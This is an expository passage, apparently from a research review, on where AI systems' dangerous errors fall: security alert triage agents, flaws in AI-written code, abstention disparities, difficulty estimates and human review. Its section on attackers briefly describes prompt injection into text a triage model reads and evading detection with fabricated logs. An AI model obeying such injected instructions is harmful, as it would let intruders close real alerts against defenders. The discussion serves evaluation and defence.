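*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI agent at Amazon Web Services, gives the clearest account of both kinds of error. *SIR-Bench* recreated 129 patterns from Amazon's incident records in test cloud accounts, then varied them to make 475 real incidents and 319 false alarms.

| | Incidents caught | False alarms rejected | Weighted score |
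|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 97.1% | 73.4% | 0.94 |
| Human analysts | 85–90% | 70–80% | about 0.86 |

If $D$ is the share of incidents caught and $R$ the share of false alarms rejected, the weighted score is

$$F_3 = \frac{10}{9/D + 1/R}.$$

The formula printed in the paper swaps the two rates, but the reported scores match the version given here. The score gives catching incidents nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms. Begimher and colleagues chose this weight because a missed attacker keeps access to the system, while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. They also argue that a language model has probably investigated badly if it misses an attack, but may just be cautious if it raises a false alarm. The human figures are rough estimates from everyday operations, not results on the same cases.

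The heavier weight distinguishes misses from false alarms but treats all misses alike. The published percentages imply that the agent missed 6 of 100 misconfigurations, 5 of 186 cases of unauthorised access, 2 of 54 malicious programs and 1 of 135 password-guessing attacks. These categories group incidents by type of attack, not by severity, and a misconfigured storage folder might expose nothing important or an entire customer database. The figures therefore don't show whether this agent's misses concentrate in the most serious incidents.

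The agent could also catch an incident without finding out how serious it was. In real incidents, it found only 41.9 percent of the facts that experts expected an investigation to add to the original alert. For example, an agent that reported a stolen password but missed that the thief had copied the customer database would still get credit for catching the incident.

Researchers have tested few of these systems in working security centres. An exception is AACT, which Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*. AACT learns from analysts' past decisions about similar alerts and closes new ones they probably would not have investigated. The security company Sophos ran it on about 3.1 million customer alerts over six months. It closed 61 percent of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36 percent. In the data used to develop AACT, analysts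 had investigated 13.5 percent of alerts. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved investigation, AACT would have closed about 5,700 of those by mistake.

The 1.36 percent counts all those alerts equally, so it does not show whether they were minor. The rate could easily be split by severity, because every Sophos alert has a severity score. AACT is also judged against analysts' decisions. If analysts routinely dismissed a certain kind of attack, closing alerts about it would count as correct.

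*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the review of security alerts among several AI agents. One agent picks which checks to run, others search the organisation's records, and another writes the verdict. The system escalates an alert if any check points to a problem. On alerts that needed action, it had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity (the share of alerts needing action that were escalated) and precision (the share of escalated alerts that needed action). A score of 0.78 is possible with any sensitivity from 64 to 100 percent, so even the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 36 percent, and the published results do not narrow this range.

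Wei and colleagues report that CORTEX lowered the false positive rate from 24.9 to 14.2 percent. But they calculate this rate from the alerts that a system judged to need no action, so it may measure missed incidents rather than false alarms. They give no results by severity.

A more accurate model can still miss more attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 96, but both of GPT-5's errors were missed attacks, while all four of Claude's were false alarms. Claude missed none of the 50 attacks in the test, but with so few attacks, its true miss rate could still be almost 6 percent. A second set of alerts had only five attacks, and Claude caught four.

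One system, AIDR, does have a separate figure for serious alerts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*. It grades each alert as low, medium, high or critical risk. They tested it on data like its training data and on a separate collection of network traffic with unfamiliar kinds of attack.

| Test data | All alerts graded correctly | High and critical alerts caught |
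|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 72.1% | 68.3% |
| Unfamiliar, after training on 500 examples | 81.7% | 80.1% |
| Unfamiliar, with a stronger method of adaptation | 85.2% | 85.9% |

AIDR handled serious alerts about as well as alerts in general, so its errors do not seem to concentrate in them. On unfamiliar data, it did slightly worse on serious alerts. Zhao and colleagues give no corresponding rate for low and medium alerts, which would show the difference more clearly. If half of the unfamiliar alerts were serious, for example, AIDR would have graded about 76 percent of the others correctly. The two columns may also be scored differently, because grading a critical alert as high is an error in the first but might count as catching a serious alert in the second.

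Familiarity mattered much more than severity. AIDR missed 6.5 percent of serious alerts in familiar data and 31.7 percent in unfamiliar data.

### Why language models close real attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines how such misses happen. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company under attack and gave GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The model could search the company's security records before deciding whether to close or escalate each alert. It missed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts under each of five common ways of organising its work. The table shows three of the five, along with AIDA, a system the researchers designed afterwards. The accuracy figures are calculated from the published scores.

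| Method | Accuracy | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Close every alert | 82.0% | 225 (100%) |
| A few searches, then a decision | 92.6% | 91 (40.4%) |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 90.0% | 122 (54.2%) |
| Decision, then self-checking questions | 81.8% | 158 (70.2%) |
| AIDA | 98.5% | 7 (3.1%) |

The system was 92.6 percent accurate but missed two in five attack alerts. The method with self-checking questions was slightly less accurate than closing every alert.

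Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. With one method, the model closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but 30.3 percent when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. When the model reviewed its own decisions, it introduced more errors than it corrected. The self-checking questions corrected 25 wrong decisions and changed 132 correct ones to wrong, and another form of self-review corrected 16 and made 79 wrong. The model also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although only closing ends the investigation. With four of the five methods, it had found fewer records when it closed an alert than when it escalated one.

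AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. The third agent overturned 31 proposals, all correctly, but all 31 alerts were false alarms. The review therefore caught no attacks that the first agent had missed, so the drop in misses must have come from the first agent's investigation. In a smaller test, that agent caught as many attacks on its own as the full system did.

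AIDA's misses may have concentrated in the rarer phases of the attack. It missed only 3 of the 220 alerts from the two most common phases, in which the attacker searched a website for hidden folders and for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for building websites. It missed 4 of the 5 alerts from the two rarest phases: all three from a scan for network services and one of the two from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains an administrator's powers. Tsegai and colleagues consider five alerts too few to draw a conclusion.

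AIDA's misses are reported by attack phase, which is a rough guide to severity because privilege escalation is usually far more dangerous than scanning. All but two of the 225 attack alerts came from some kind of scanning, so AIDA's 3.1 percent miss rate is almost no evidence of how it performs in the most dangerous phase. In a second simulated attack that included password cracking and data theft, AIDA missed 1 of 20 attack alerts, and that one came from a search for hidden folders. Twenty alerts spread over so many phases are also too few to compare miss rates between phases.

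Scores that combine misses and false alarms can be higher for the more dangerous system. When AIDA was run with several other models on a sample containing 54 attack alerts, Qwen3.5 9B missed four attacks and raised one false alarm, for an F1 score of 0.95. Gemma4 31B missed none but raised about 31 false alarms, and it scored only 0.78. Gemma is still the better choice if a missed attack is at least eight times as bad as a false alarm.

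### Attackers who choose their cases

In all these tests, researchers set the mix of cases before running the system. In practice, attackers who learn which activity a defence overlooks can change that mix by doing more of it. Tumours do not adapt in this way to a hospital's new software.

Suppose that a triage system misses 1 percent of attacks of nine types and 31 percent of attacks of a tenth. Of 1,000 attacks, 950 come from opportunists and do 1 unit of harm each if missed, while 50 come from skilled attackers and do 50 units each. If both groups use all ten types equally, the system misses 4 percent of each group's attacks, or 38 opportunistic attacks and 2 skilled ones, for a total harm of 138. Errors are then unrelated to stakes. If the skilled attackers all switch to the tenth type, the system misses 15.5 of their attacks on average, and the expected harm rises almost sixfold to 813,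 even though the system is as good as before at detecting each type. The overall miss rate rises only from 4 to 5.4 percent.

Several findings suggest weaknesses that attackers could exploit. AIDR missed almost five times as many serious alerts when the attacks were unfamiliar, so an attacker with a new technique would face a much weaker defence than the main test suggests. GPT-4.1 closed most attack alerts when its searches found nothing, which could help an intruder who leaves few records. Attackers also control some of the text that a triage system reads, such as the web addresses they request. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in such text.

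*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how overloaded human analysts also leave gaps for sophisticated attackers when they switch off whole classes of alert or skim the queue by severity score. A system such as AACT, which learns from analysts' decisions, could reproduce those gaps.

Attackers do search for weaknesses. The intruder at the Illinois centre tried several servers without success before finding the misconfigured database. But that intruder was looking for an insecure server, not for a type of attack whose alerts the triage system wrongly closes. The latter is harder to find, because an attacker usually cannot see which alerts a system closes, and failed attempts may draw attention. The type of attack that is easiest to hide may also be useless for the attacker's purpose.

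There is little measured evidence that attackers exploit automated triage in this way. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies and list resistance to adversaries among the field's persistent gaps. Zhao and colleagues say attackers could in theory evade AIDR with fabricated log entries, but call this "undemonstrated in practice". Researchers could measure the effect by hiring security testers to attack a triage system in rounds, telling them after each one which attacks got through. If the miss rate rose from round to round, a test with a fixed set of attacks would understate the danger.

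### Flaws in AI-written code

The errors that remain in AI-written software include security flaws in programs that otherwise work. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to each write three Python scripts that an office worker might want. One collected product prices from websites, one sent emails to a list of people, and one sorted files into folders. All nine scripts did what the prompts asked, so they would have passed a test of function alone. But the researchers also had Claude Code, an AI programming tool from Anthropic, review the scripts, and it reported security flaws in every one. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 17 classes of flaw.

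They scored each class with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used measure of how severe a software flaw is. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as high and 9.0 or more as critical. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoSA*, set out how version 3 of the system works. For a flaw that affects only the program containing it, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

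$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

Exploitability depends on how remotely an attacker can reach the flaw ($AV$), how complex the attack is ($AC$), what access the attacker needs beforehand ($PR$) and whether a user must act first ($UI$). Impact depends on the loss of confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$), each set at 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. A flaw with the worst value on all seven metrics scores 9.8. If an attacker could exploit it only from the same computer instead of over a network, $AV$ would fall from 0.85 to 0.55 and the score to 8.4, which would lower the flaw's rating from critical to high.

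Kahn and Hastings multiplied the severity score of each class of flaw by the number of AI models whose code contained it. Eleven of the 17 classes made up about 80 percent of the total, which is only mild concentration because 11 classes are 65 percent of the list. Most of that concentration comes from how widespread the flaws were rather than how severe they were. Nine classes appeared in code from all three models, five in code from two, and three in code from one. If every class had the same severity score, the 11 most widespread would still make up about 78 percent of the total.

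Severity has so little effect partly because CVSS scores cover a narrow range. The web script would fetch any address it was given, a flaw that could let an attacker reach a company's internal systems and that scored 9.3. Leftover code that never runs, which is a nuisance for whoever maintains the script, scored 4.8. The weighting therefore treats the first flaw as less than twice as bad as the second. If the first were actually 50 times as bad, harm would be far more concentrated than the 80 percent figure suggests.

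The base score also doesn't reflect where a program runs or what it protects, so a flaw gets the same score on a hobbyist's laptop as on a hospital server. CVSS has optional adjustments for local conditions, but Kahn and Hastings used the base scores and assumed a reasonable worst case. For instance, the flaw in the web script is dangerous only if an attacker can supply the address, but in the script they asked for, the person running it supplies the address.

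The list of flaws is also uncertain, because nobody checked Claude Code's findings by hand and the researchers had told it to list no more than five per script. It reached that limit every time, so the typical number of flaws per script is unknown. The limit probably excluded minor flaws more often than serious ones, so the share of severe flaws may look too high.

Severity scores can be hard to assign. Jiang, Li and colleagues discuss a flaw in image-decoding software. The faulty code looks as if an attacker could reach it only from the same computer, but another part of the program can download images from the internet, and the flaw is officially scored as reachable over a network. Their automated method, which examines the surrounding program, matched the official severity band for only 47 percent of flaws. Language models without extra training, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4,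 matched it for 18 to 33 percent when asked directly, and for 15 to 35 percent when several agents based on the same model answered in turn.

The results also show how accuracy can hide errors on rarer ratings. The method rated loss of availability correctly 83 percent of the time, but its F1 score averaged over the possible ratings was only 0.44. A company that used such ratings to decide which flaws to fix first could delay fixing a critical one, though the published figures do not show how often the method underrated critical flaws.

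Kahn and Hastings tested no human-written scripts, so it is still unclear whether the flaws in AI-written code are more severe than those in human programmers' code. Public records of software flaws are a poor substitute because they contain flaws that somebody found and thought worth reporting, usually in published software. People rarely look for or report flaws in small office scripts. A fair comparison would give programmers the same three tasks and have security experts review all the scripts without knowing who or what had written them.

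## Whether confidence, expert difficulty and human review identify the dangerous errors

Dangerous errors would matter much less if people knew in advance which cases would produce them. A hospital could send those cases to a specialist and leave the rest to software. To do this, it would need a warning sign available before the right answer is known, such as low model confidence, difficulty for experts, or an objection from a reviewer.

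ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings were nearly the same for right and wrong answers, but the chatbot wrote those ratings when asked for them. Selective prediction usually relies instead on the probabilities that many classifiers calculate for each possible answer.

### Abstention and the worst-served group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether abstaining on low-confidence cases helps everyone. They chose five datasets on which earlier researchers had found models relying on a misleading feature, and divided each dataset into groups by that feature and the correct answer. In a set of chest X-rays, for example, one group had fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other device. As with collapsed lungs, these patients may not have been treated yet.

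The models had no access to the group labels. As the researchers raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The table shows the results for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy when the model decided every case.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy in the worst group as the model abstained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
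| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rose, then fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Rose, then fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negative words such as "not" | Rose slowly |

Even the last result widened the accuracy gap between groups. When the model decided only half of the MultiNLI cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst. The error rate therefore fell by less than a third in the worst group but by more than three-quarters in the next-worst. A different measure of confidence, which runs the model several times with random parts switched off, gave similar results on the five datasets.

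### The margin argument

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define a case's margin. If the model is right, the margin equals its confidence, and if the model is wrong, the margin is minus its confidence. For a yes-or-no question, they calculate confidence from the probability $p$ that the model gives its chosen answer:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 50 percent gives a confidence of 0, 88 percent gives 1, and 98 percent gives 2. A margin of −2 therefore means that the model was 98 percent sure of a wrong answer. If the system abstains whenever confidence is below 1, it removes every case with a margin between −1 and 1. Its accuracy on the remaining cases depends on how many have margins above 1 and how many have margins below −1.

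Suppose a model handles 900 common cases and 100 rare ones. In each group, the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 for common cases and −0.25 for rare ones. The model therefore gets slightly more than half of the rare cases wrong.

| | Common: right | Common: wrong | Rare: right | Rare: wrong | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
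| System decides every case | 840 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 93% | 40% | 88% |
| System abstains below a confidence of 1 | 622 | 6 | 11 | 23 | 99% | 32% | 96% |

Abstention raises overall accuracy by eight points but lowers accuracy on the rare cases the system still decides. The share of all errors that fall on rare cases rises from half to four-fifths.

The cause is the position of the bell curve. If its centre is $\mu$, then among cases with confidence $c$, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones is

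$$\frac{e^{-(c-\mu)^2/2}}{e^{-(-c-\mu)^2/2}} = e^{2\mu c}.$$

When $\mu$ is positive, the ratio of right to wrong answers grows with confidence. Common cases have 20 right answers for each wrong one at a confidence of 1, and about 400 at a confidence of 2. When $\mu$ is negative, the ratio shrinks as confidence grows. The model gets 38 percent of rare cases right when it is 88 percent sure, but only 27 percent when it is 98 percent sure, so a higher confidence threshold keeps the cases it most often gets wrong.

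Jones and colleagues prove a more general version for symmetric distributions that meet a condition on their shape, as bell curves do. Raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if it is at least 50 percent when the system decides every case, and never raises it if it starts below 50 percent. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group started below 50 percent and fell with higher thresholds, as the theorem predicts. On Waterbirds and the chest X-rays, it started above 50 percent, but the theorem does not apply because the margins were lopsided, with a long tail of confident mistakes.

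A group that starts above 50 percent can still fall behind. The researchers compared each system with an imaginary one that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the example above, this imaginary system would be right on about two-thirds of the rare cases it kept, twice the actual rate. To do as well as the imaginary system at every threshold, a worst group with accuracy above 50 percent must satisfy

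$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{\text{error rate of the others}}{\text{error rate of the worst group}},$$

where $f(0)$ is the density of a group's cases at zero confidence. If the worst group has four times the error rate, it needs at least four times the density of cases on which the model is completely unsure. In other words, the model must be unsure about the group it often gets wrong, and confident models seldom are.

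Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group DRO, a method that minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g].$$

Training with group DRO made accuracy much more equal across groups before any abstention. The worst group's margins also became similar to those of the other groups, although the method does not directly aim for that. Abstention then consistently raised the worst group's accuracy at about the same rate as in the random comparison, with small gaps on Waterbirds and the chest X-rays. But group DRO requires group labels during training, and hidden stratification is a problem because those labels are missing.

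The finding is less alarming if the system passes its undecided cases to competent people. In the example, abstention sends 66 of the 100 rare cases and 30 percent of the common ones to a person, and the system's own errors on rare cases fall from 60 to 23. Accuracy on the rare cases it still answers drops because it withholds a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Patients in the rare group are safer overall if people decide the 66 cases well, but in more danger if doctors assume that the system is reliable whenever it gives an answer.

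### Who gets an uncertain prediction

Abstention also determines who gets a decision from a person alone. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider this under British discrimination law. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives both outcomes an equal chance. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would treat a loan applicant as uncertain if it put the chance of default between about 24 and 76 percent.

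Lenders often have less complete records for people from groups that banks have historically turned away, so a model's predictions about them may be uncertain more often. If the model withholds uncertain predictions, these applicants wait longer and depend more on the judgement of an individual loan officer. Two equally reliable borrowers could go through different processes because one belongs to a group with less training data. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful even though the same confidence threshold applies to everyone.

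They prefer "selective friction", which always shows the loan officer the prediction but adds a yellow flag if it is uncertain. They think this is easier to defend legally but do not know whether it leads to better decisions. It is also unclear whether withholding a prediction helps when the question is about the future, since a loan officer can't look up whether someone will default. Their lending and reoffending examples are hypothetical, so the examples do not show how unevenly uncertainty is distributed in real models. Neither approach would catch a confident mistake, because the loan officer would see the prediction without a flag.

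### Errors on problems that look easy

A language model can also estimate how hard a problem is before trying to solve it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested these estimates with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem also had a version with an added passage that looked relevant but did not change the answer. Thirty-eight models attempted every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation, producing 45,402 graded answers.

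The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table uses the ratings of the clean versions.

| Model's own difficulty rating | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with red herring | Drop in points | Model never solved the clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
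| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The red herring did the most damage on problems that models rated as easy. Akimitsu notes that human reviewers are also least likely to check these problems. Models rated the versions with a red herring as slightly easier than the clean ones, by 0.18 points, though that difference could be due to chance.

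Part of the pattern arises because a red herring cannot lower a model's accuracy on a problem it never solves, and such problems are three times as common in the bottom row as in the top one. When Akimitsu left out problems that a model solved less than half the time, the link between perceived difficulty and damage was only half as strong and no longer statistically significant. Models still erred most often on the problems they rated hardest, so the difficulty rating is somewhat informative, but not enough to rely on. If a person reviewed the hardest-rated row of the red-herring versions, they would check 17 percent of the work and catch about 22 percent of the errors.

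Other warning signs did no better. When models had to explain their reasoning, their final answer followed from it about as often with the red herring (84.6 percent) as without it (85.9 percent). Repeating the question didn't reveal the problem either, since answers were on average almost as stable across the five attempts with the red herring as without it. Models that reason at length before answering gave slightly less consistent answers when misled, while those without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The questions were exam problems with one right answer, and Akimitsu added the red herrings on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often irrelevant details mislead models in ordinary work, although medical records and legal files contain many such details.

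### Do models fail where people do?

An organisation could ignore what a model reports about itself and send it only cases that experts find easy. This works if those cases are also easy for models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that tasks that were easy for people tended to be easy for the models of the time. But making models larger and training them to follow instructions had not produced a range of easy tasks where users could fully rely on them. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though these were hand-picked.

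The problem has shrunk since then but has not gone away. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and at least three of four people had solved the original question in each group, usually in about a minute.

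On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time, while people averaged 90.8 percent on the original questions. But on average, the five models answered all four variants in a group correctly on four attempts in a row for only 85.8 percent of the groups. If a model with 97 percent accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61 percent of the time, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of wrong answers involved visual perception. A buyer could find such weak spots by testing the model repeatedly, but not by asking people which questions are hard. The benchmark overstates how common these failures are because it includes only questions that at least one model got wrong during development.

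Human and machine difficulty partly overlap on puzzles and quizzes. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 17.8 percent of the items on which all three human judgements were wrong and 46.8 percent of those on which all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 items on which all three were wrong. A rule that withholds cases from a model because people find them difficult can therefore exclude cases where a strong model would be useful.

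Models also fail on questions that people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in another set of word puzzles, models missed easy words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92 percent of the time. Which puzzles were hard was more similar between models than between any model and people, although the two comparisons used different units. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that two-thirds of people correctly answered with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

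Familiarity with the topic may explain some of the mismatch. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models' average accuracy on French trivia fell from 60 percent on beginner questions to 48 percent on expert ones. On the six topics hardest for models, however, they did little better than guessing at every level, while five French speakers did well on the beginner questions and gradually worse on the harder ones. The researchers picked those topics because models had done badly on them, so low scores were likely at every level. Still, a beginner question about an unfamiliar subject may be hard for a model for the same reason that a routine question about a rare disease is.

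None of these tests involved professional work. Grading schoolwork comes closer. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded children's short written answers to ten questions. Each result was a measure of how well the model's grades agreed with human grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. Hardy measured how hard each question was for people to grade by how well two human graders agreed.

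How consistently people graded a question was not reliably linked to how well models did on it. Some of the questions that people graded most consistently were among the hardest for models. The kind of question did matter, since models agreed with people less on reading comprehension than on science. Hardy concludes that agreement between human graders is a good check on label quality but a poor guide to what a model will get wrong.

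The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 890 results, because there were only ten questions and therefore only ten levels of human difficulty. Hardy's most cautious analysis estimated an effect of almost exactly zero, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.27 to 0.28, so there could be a real link in either direction. Graders may also disagree because the marking scheme is vague rather than because the task is demanding.

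Even if models tended to fail on the cases experts find difficult, sending those cases to experts would leave many errors uncorrected, because the experts would often fail on them too. Experts could correct the model's errors if they failed on different cases, but expert difficulty would then not show which cases to review.

### Errors that clinicians and models share

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a language model. A clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The model then gets the same information, and evaluators compare both with the correct answer. Amoei and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented audit of 1,000 cases:

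| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0 percent of cases, the model alone in 6.0 percent, and both in 1.5 percent. In total, the clinician is wrong in 9.5 percent and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

$$0.095 \times 0.075 = 0.71\%$$

of cases. The actual figure is 2.1 times as high. When the model is right, the clinician errs 8.6 percent of the time, but when the model is wrong, the clinician errs 20 percent of the time. A clinician is therefore a weaker safeguard than the overall error rate of 9.5 percent suggests.

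The hospital should decide in advance how much overlap it will accept. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if the rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if the errors were independent, which here means a limit of about 0.86 percent. The model in the example narrowly fails because the 95 percent interval for the observed rate, 0.9 to 2.5 percent, lies entirely above the limit. If the interval had included the limit, the hospital would have had to audit more cases or restrict the model's use. The test is demanding, since even a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

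They also recommend a separate, tighter limit for cases that could lead to serious harm, because a shared error matters more in a heart attack than in a cold. They do not say how tight. If 1 case in 100 is that serious, an audit of 1,000 contains only ten such cases, far too few to check the limit.

As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published such an audit from a hospital that was about to use a language model. The related evidence they cite is mixed. Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that the physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model is. But Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together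 much more often than expected by chance, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

### What reviewers miss

The invented audit measures clinicians who have not seen the model's answer, but a reviewer usually has. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), cited by Amoei and colleagues, physicians who received wrong advice from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. In the audit, clinicians were right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model got wrong. A loss of 16 points would reduce that to about 48.

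Clinicians' opinions also influence the model's answers. In 58 cases from another trial, Everett and colleagues (2026) found that the model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. A model that has been given the doctor's opinion is no longer an independent check on it. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and a second clinician to settle any disagreement.

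Reviewers also catch some kinds of error far more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department in which a language model drafted the documents for 58 patients. Clinicians edited 48 of the drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the patient's record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A doctor who knows the patient can spot an unsupported statement more easily than a wrong expansion, which can look like ordinary medical language.

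Clinicians changed 83 percent of the drafts but missed 73 percent of the wrong expansions, so counting edits would have overstated how thorough the review was. None of the discrepancies in the final medical records was serious, so the trial shows that reviewers overlook plausible errors but does not show that they overlook dangerous ones. With only 58 drafts, it cannot rule out serious mistakes in up to 5 percent of drafts.

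Wout Schellaert, who worked on the 2024 study of larger models, says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely too much on models and "cannot recognise incorrect results at different difficulty levels". His claim is stronger than the discharge trial supports, since clinicians in that trial caught most of the invented statements. Explanations may not help them catch the rest. Sargeant and colleagues cite studies in which an explanation made people more likely to accept a prediction whether or not it was right.

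### Training against dangerous errors

If nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous errors afterwards, developers can try to make a model commit fewer of them. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, multiply the usual training penalty for each image by a number that depends on the kind of mistake:

$$\mathcal{L} = M_{y,\hat{y}} \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}},$$

where $y$ is the true diagnosis, $\hat{y}$ is the model's current answer and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the standard loss. In their main version, $M$ is 1 if the model is right or confuses two harmless conditions or two malignant ones, 5 if it calls a harmless condition malignant, and 20 if it calls a malignant one harmless. They call that last mistake fatal. Ordinary class weights, by contrast, depend only on the true diagnosis, so they penalise all mistakes about a melanoma equally.

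On photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, the model made 56 fatal errors, compared with 121 for a widely used method called focal loss. That is 18 percent of malignant lesions rather than 39 percent. False alarms rose from 176 to 252. Avoiding 65 fatal errors is worth 76 more false alarms if missing a malignant lesion is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Overall accuracy fell from 80.9 to 76.1 percent, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the more dangerous model. The published counts do not fully match those accuracy figures. Adding the confusions within each category gives 410 errors for focal loss and 417 for the model, which would have left accuracy almost unchanged.

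The choice of penalties matters a great deal:

| Training method | Malignant lesions called harmless | F1 score, averaged over the seven types |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 39.4% | 0.692 |
| Ordinary class weights | 25.7% | 0.633 |
| Penalty of 10 for both false alarms and fatal errors | 32.6% | 0.650 |
| Penalties of 5 and 20 | 18.2% | 0.595 |
| Penalties of 1 and 20 | 3.6% | 0.455 |

With no extra penalty for false alarms, the model missed very few malignant lesions because it had learned to call most lesions malignant. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates recommend setting the penalty for fatal errors according to the severity of the disease, then adjusting the penalty for false alarms until their number is tolerable.

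The effect on accuracy varied between diseases and models. On slides of prostate tissue, one type of model's fatal error rate fell from 10.7 to 0.8 percent, but its accuracy also fell, from 71.1 to 57.8 percent. Another type's fatal error rate fell from 9.1 to 6.2 percent, while its accuracy rose from 63.6 to 69.3 percent. On brain scans, fatal errors were already at or near zero, so there was little room to reduce them.

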